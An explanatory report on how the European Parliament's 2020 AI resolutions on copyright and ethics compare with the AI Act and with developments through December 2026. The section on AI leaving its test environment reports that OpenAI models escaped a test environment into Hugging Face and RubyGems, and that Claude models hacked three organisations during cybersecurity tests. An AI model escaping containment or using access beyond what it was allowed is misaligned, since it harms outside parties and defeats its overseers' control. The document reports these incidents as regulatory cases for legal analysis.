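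EU law presumes that the person named as a work's author is the author, and lets that person start infringement proceedings. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes the study's warning that publishers might exploit this presumption by putting a human name on AI output. The study did not cover training data. It also did not settle whether more protection would benefit the economy, a large part of what Parliament wanted to know.

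The report did not influence the European Patent Office's decision on DABUS, an AI system that its creator, Stephen Thaler, had named as the inventor in two applications. The office refused both in January 2020, three months before Séjourné's draft. Barnoldlaw, citing the study, reports that the office reasoned that AI cannot be named as an inventor because it has no legal personality. The office's board of appeal upheld the refusals in December 2021, after Parliament's vote, but it applied the European Patent Convention, which is not EU law.

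There is a slightly stronger case that the report influenced Article 53 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Providers of these models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including any reservations of rights under Article 4 of the copyright directive, and must publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither duty. Parliament added a requirement to summarise copyrighted training data to its negotiating position in June 2023, and the copyright policy requirement was added in its negotiations with the Council later that year.

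The summary requirement seems much more likely to have resulted from the release of ChatGPT, which drew wide attention to creators' complaints about AI training, than from an earlier non-binding resolution. But the summary does address the tracing problem that MEPs raised in 2020, and Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, already knew the arguments from that year.

### Where things stood in 2026

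Parliament returned to the subject on 10 March 2026 with *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, another non-binding resolution from JURI. Axel Voss was the rapporteur, and the resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It cites Séjourné's 2020 resolution. MEPs had worried in 2020 that Europe would lack AI investment, but by 2026 they were at least as worried about AI companies taking creators' work without paying.

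MEPs wanted providers to publish an itemised list of the protected works they had used. If a provider was not fully transparent, a court would presume that it had used the works in question unless it proved otherwise. Models trained outside the EU would also have to comply with EU copyright law or stay off the EU market. MEPs asked the Commission to look into payment for past use, and rejected a flat fee that would license everything at once.

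In 2020, Parliament said that AI-generated works "might not" be eligible for copyright. It has since insisted that fully AI-generated content that fails the usual copyright criteria "should remain ineligible", and that the law should make clear that such content is in the public domain. Anyone could then reuse the words and melody of our prompted song.

The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It was preparing a review of the 2019 directive, including the exceptions for text and data mining, and finishing a study on a register where copyright holders could reserve their rights. It promised to explore further ways to help copyright holders find out what providers had used, but did not commit to the presumption. It did not respond to the paragraph on AI-generated works.

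The Commission also defended the template it had published in July 2025 for the training summaries. Providers must describe their datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, with a lower threshold for small companies. A songwriter could learn from a summary that a provider had scraped a particular lyrics site, but not whether it had used a particular song.

Courts have begun to decide what Article 4 and the research exception allow. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that the non-profit LAION was allowed to copy a photograph while building a training dataset, because it was doing scientific research. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover this.

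The EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for every member state. Its first case on generative AI, C-250/25, began when a Hungarian publisher sued Google over its chatbot's use of press articles. The case was still pending when the Commission replied to Parliament.

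## How far did the AI Act follow the ethics report?

Parliament got roughly the kind of law it had asked for, but not its own text. Like García del Blanco's draft, the AI Act is a regulation that puts heavy duties on listed high-risk uses. Much of what the two share was already in the White Paper, though, and in April 2021 the Commission left out most of what Parliament had added. MEPs recovered some of this when they negotiated the final Act, but not the public authority's check on high-risk AI. For most high-risk uses, including CV screening, the company that makes the software does the check itself.

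### What the Commission acknowledged

Under a 2010 agreement with Parliament, the Commission has three months to report how it will follow up a request under Article 225. It must then propose a law within a year of the request, put one in its next work programme, or explain why it will not propose one. The Commission met the one-year deadline by proposing the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parltrack's file on the ethics report lists no separate written reply, so the best guide to the Commission's answer is the explanatory memorandum to the proposal, COM(2021) 206.

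In the memorandum, the Commission named the ethics resolution, noted that the resolution contained the text of a regulation, and recalled von der Leyen's promise about such requests from Parliament. It wrote that its proposal "takes into account" the resolution, subject to the same principles von der Leyen had listed in 2019. It did not credit any particular article to Parliament.

Recital 8 of the final Act states that the regulation "ensures the protection of ethical principles, as specifically requested by the European Parliament". A footnote cites the ethics resolution. The Commission had already put this sentence in its 2021 proposal, so MEPs did not add it later.

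The Commission clearly knew the resolution and wanted to be seen responding to it, but it would probably have proposed a law anyway. When Parliament voted, the Commission's work programme already called for legislation on the "security, liability, fundamental rights and data aspects" of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*. At a summit that began on the day JURI voted, the EU's national leaders, whom the same recital cites, had also asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI.

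### The White Paper as a common source

The resemblance between Parliament's text and the Act is weaker evidence of Parliament's influence than it looks, because both drew on the Commission's earlier work. Parliament's cumulative list comes from the White Paper's test of sector and use. The annex repeats the White Paper's examples of public services, except employment services. The White Paper also treated AI for recruitment as high-risk in every sector, so even the CV-screening tool was on the list partly because of the Commission.

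The Commission expert group's guidelines contained seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They included human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and non-discrimination, which all reappear in Parliament's report and in the Act. Parliament's report cites both the guidelines and the White Paper.

The parts of the report that the White Paper had not proposed are a better test. Parliament wanted an official environmental assessment of all high-risk AI, a certificate of ethical compliance, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that covered military AI. The 2021 proposal contained none of these. It did require a CE marking, which manufacturers put on toys and machinery to declare that the products meet EU rules, but the EU had used that marking for decades.

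The Commission also dropped the cumulative test, which it had devised itself. Annex III of its proposal listed specific uses under eight areas, such as education and law enforcement. This avoided the mismatches that left waste management without a sector in Parliament's annex. A second category of high-risk AI covered safety-critical parts of products the EU already regulated, such as medical devices.

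| Feature | Parliament, October 2020 | Commission, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | Both sector and use must be listed | Specific uses in eight areas, plus AI in regulated products | Same, with an exemption for minor tasks | Taken up in a different form |
| Who assesses | National authority | Usually the provider | Usually the provider | Left out |
| Human oversight and halting | Full oversight at any time; people can halt the AI | Oversight built in, with a way to stop the system | Same, and employers and other deployers must assign competent overseers | Taken up and extended |
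| Certificate or CE marking | European certificate of ethical compliance | CE marking | CE marking | Replaced |
| Biometric identification | Public authorities only, for substantial public interests | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions | Same, with tighter conditions | Commission chose stricter rules for police |
| Environment | Official assessment of all high-risk AI | Voluntary codes | Voluntary codes; energy records for general-purpose models | Restored in small part |
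| Redress | Right to seek redress; complaints to the authority | No individual right | Complaints to the authority; right to an explanation | Restored in part |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Recital only, for public authorities | None | Duty on public bodies and some companies | Parliament won more than it had drafted |
| Whistleblowers | Protected under a 2019 directive | No provision | Protected under the same directive | Restored |
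| Military AI | Covered | Excluded | Excluded, along with national security | Left out |
| EU-level body | Commission or designated EU bodies coordinate | Board of national authorities | AI Office inside the Commission, plus a board | Taken up and extended |

### The CV-screening tool under the Act

Annex III covers recruitment, explicitly including software that filters applications and evaluates candidates. It also covers AI that monitors and evaluates existing staff, which Parliament's list did not include.

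Suppose the maker of our CV-screening tool, which the Act calls a provider, wants to sell it in Spain. The provider must manage the tool's risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in activity logs and a means of human oversight. It then checks the tool against the Act's requirements itself, signs a declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. No authority has to approve the tool before an employer starts using it.

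Under Parliament's text, a Spanish authority would have assessed the tool and issued the certificate. In the 2021 memorandum, the Commission defended self-assessment by saying that AI was innovative, regulation was at an early stage, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. This was a fair practical point, because 27 countries would have needed staff who could judge AI used in everything from exam marking to power grids. But under self-assessment, a company decides whether its own product discriminates, and a rejected applicant will rarely have the evidence to prove that it does.

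The Act relies more on punishing breaches after they happen than Parliament's text, which set no fines. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can demand the documentation and, if that and testing are not enough, the source code. Breyer had wanted the intellectual property report to include a right of this kind, but it did not.

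Under the AI Act, an employer must also tell job applicants that it is using high-risk AI to help make decisions about them, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the AI played. The draft law MEPs proposed in 2020 did not require such a notice.

The Act also covers a kind of dispute that Parliament's text left unresolved. If France restricted a CV tool lawfully on sale in Spain, and Spain objected, the Commission would decide whether the French measure was justified.

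The streaming service's film recommender, by contrast, does not have even the light duties it would have had under Parliament's text. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that minimal-risk AI has no obligations under the Act, and gives a drafting-stage estimate that 85% of AI systems would be in this category. Other EU laws, such as those on personal data, still apply to these systems.

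### What Parliament recovered

Parliament gave the proposal to its internal market and civil liberties committees, with Benifei and Tudorache as lead negotiators. JURI supplied only an opinion, which Voss drafted. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 and reached a deal with the Council that December.

MEPs wanted almost everyone who deployed high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights first. They settled for a duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that bought our CV tool would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain would not. This still goes further than the recital MEPs wrote in 2020.

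They also won the right to complain and to receive an explanation, but not the right they sought to take a national authority to court under the Act. They asked for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public places, a much tougher position than in 2020, but had to accept exceptions for the police. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification by private companies, so it covers a shop that scans its customers' faces. Under Parliament's text, the shop might have escaped the rules because of its sector.

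In 2023 Parliament also revived García del Blanco's proposed agency in another form, asking for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. The final Act has an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office and had opened a tool for whistleblowers.

The whistleblower clause looks like the clearest case of direct borrowing, because the Commission had not proposed it and its wording in the Act is almost the same as in the 2020 report. But the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 contains a nearly identical sentence, so the negotiators may have used a standard formula. Campaign groups had also pressed for impact assessments and complaint rights since 2021. The ethics report probably made these ideas familiar to MEPs, but Parliament could well have demanded them without it.

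Military AI, however, remained outside the Act. The Commission had excluded it because the EU treaties put defence under separate rules, and the negotiators widened the exclusion to national security. According to the European Parliament's summary of the resolution, MEPs had also suggested that the Commission host a working group on the ethical use of AI in defence, but the Act did not create one.

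### AI that leaves its test environment

In 2020 MEPs wanted the law to cover "all relevant stages, namely the development, the deployment and the use" of AI. But the Act resembles the EU's product safety laws, in which most duties begin when a company puts something on the market or into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, and Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Neither exclusion was in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Council added research exemptions, and Parliament's 2023 position included one for testing, so by then MEPs had moved away from their 2020 text.

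The exclusion became important in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August.

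By October, the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

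Whether the Act applies at all is disputed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry. He thought the Act clearly did not apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The breach affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

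The Commission's second argument, given to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, is that the duties on an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this, because it calls for the most powerful models to be evaluated before their first release. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. This implies that the Commission thinks at least the reporting duty can cover an incident during testing.

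The argument is easier to make about a model already on sale in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. As Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

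There may be a way around this. According to a guide by the law firm Weil, a model used only inside a company is generally outside the Act, unless it is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights. An agent that broke into another company's systems and reached personal data might well affect individuals' rights. But the definition's exclusion for research before release has no such exception.

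The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is not such testing. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data outside the laboratory. The Commission's reading seems reasonable as policy, since the damage was outside the laboratory, but the text supports it less well. The EU courts may have to decide.

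Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest power, restricting or withdrawing a model from the EU market, may do little about a model that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can claim to have shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit wanted regulators to clarify what they could require to prevent further incidents, perhaps including limits on internet access. Liability law offers limited help. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, two years after Voss's report, but later withdrew it.

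### Whether the 2020 text would have reached these cases

Parliament's text had no exemption for testing, so Scannell's main objection would not have applied. Neither company is European, so a regulator would still have needed to show that some part of the AI was developed, deployed or used in the EU for the text to apply. That would have been easy if the same model was already on offer there. If it was a research model that stayed inside an American laboratory until it escaped, the regulator would have had to argue that breaking into a platform with European customers counted as use in the EU.

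The high-risk list would have been a greater obstacle, because both the sector and the use had to be listed. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models' cybersecurity skills. This might have fallen under the sector "defence and security", but no listed use resembles it. The closest is autonomous military systems, and these were not military tests. Neither case would have qualified as high-risk, so the duties of human oversight and safety, and the authority's assessment, would not have applied to these agents.

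That would have left only the general duties that applied to all AI. An authority could have looked into a complaint but not imposed a fine under the regulation. Parliament's text thus applied to more testing than the Act does, but gave authorities very little to enforce there.

The ethics report also had no rules for general-purpose models, which are not designed for any one task. An employer's use of such a model for recruitment would have counted as high-risk, but the model itself would not have, however capable it became. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not have such rules either. Veale and Quintais (2026) note in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* that legislators added them during the negotiations.

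The Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and follow rules on copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than a certain amount of computation, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Commission's inquiries are based on these duties. Very little in them comes from the ethics report, which tied its strongest rules to particular uses of AI and did not address the possibility that a model might be dangerous before anyone had chosen a use for it.

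### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes account of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. The following already apply:

- The original bans on certain practices, and the rules on AI literacy, have applied since February 2025.
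- The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.
- The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. For example, chatbot users must know that they are dealing with AI. Providers of generative AI that was already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the rule on marking its output.
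- A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes without the person's consent has applied since 2 December 2026.

Most of what Parliament asked for in 2020 does not yet apply. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

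The European Commission justified the delay by pointing out that Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. Companies can use these standards to work out what the Act requires, which is especially important when they assess themselves. Until December 2027, more than seven years after Parliament voted to put recruitment on its list, the maker of our CV-screening tool can sell it without carrying out the Act's assessment, and employers can use it without meeting the Act's duties for high-risk systems.
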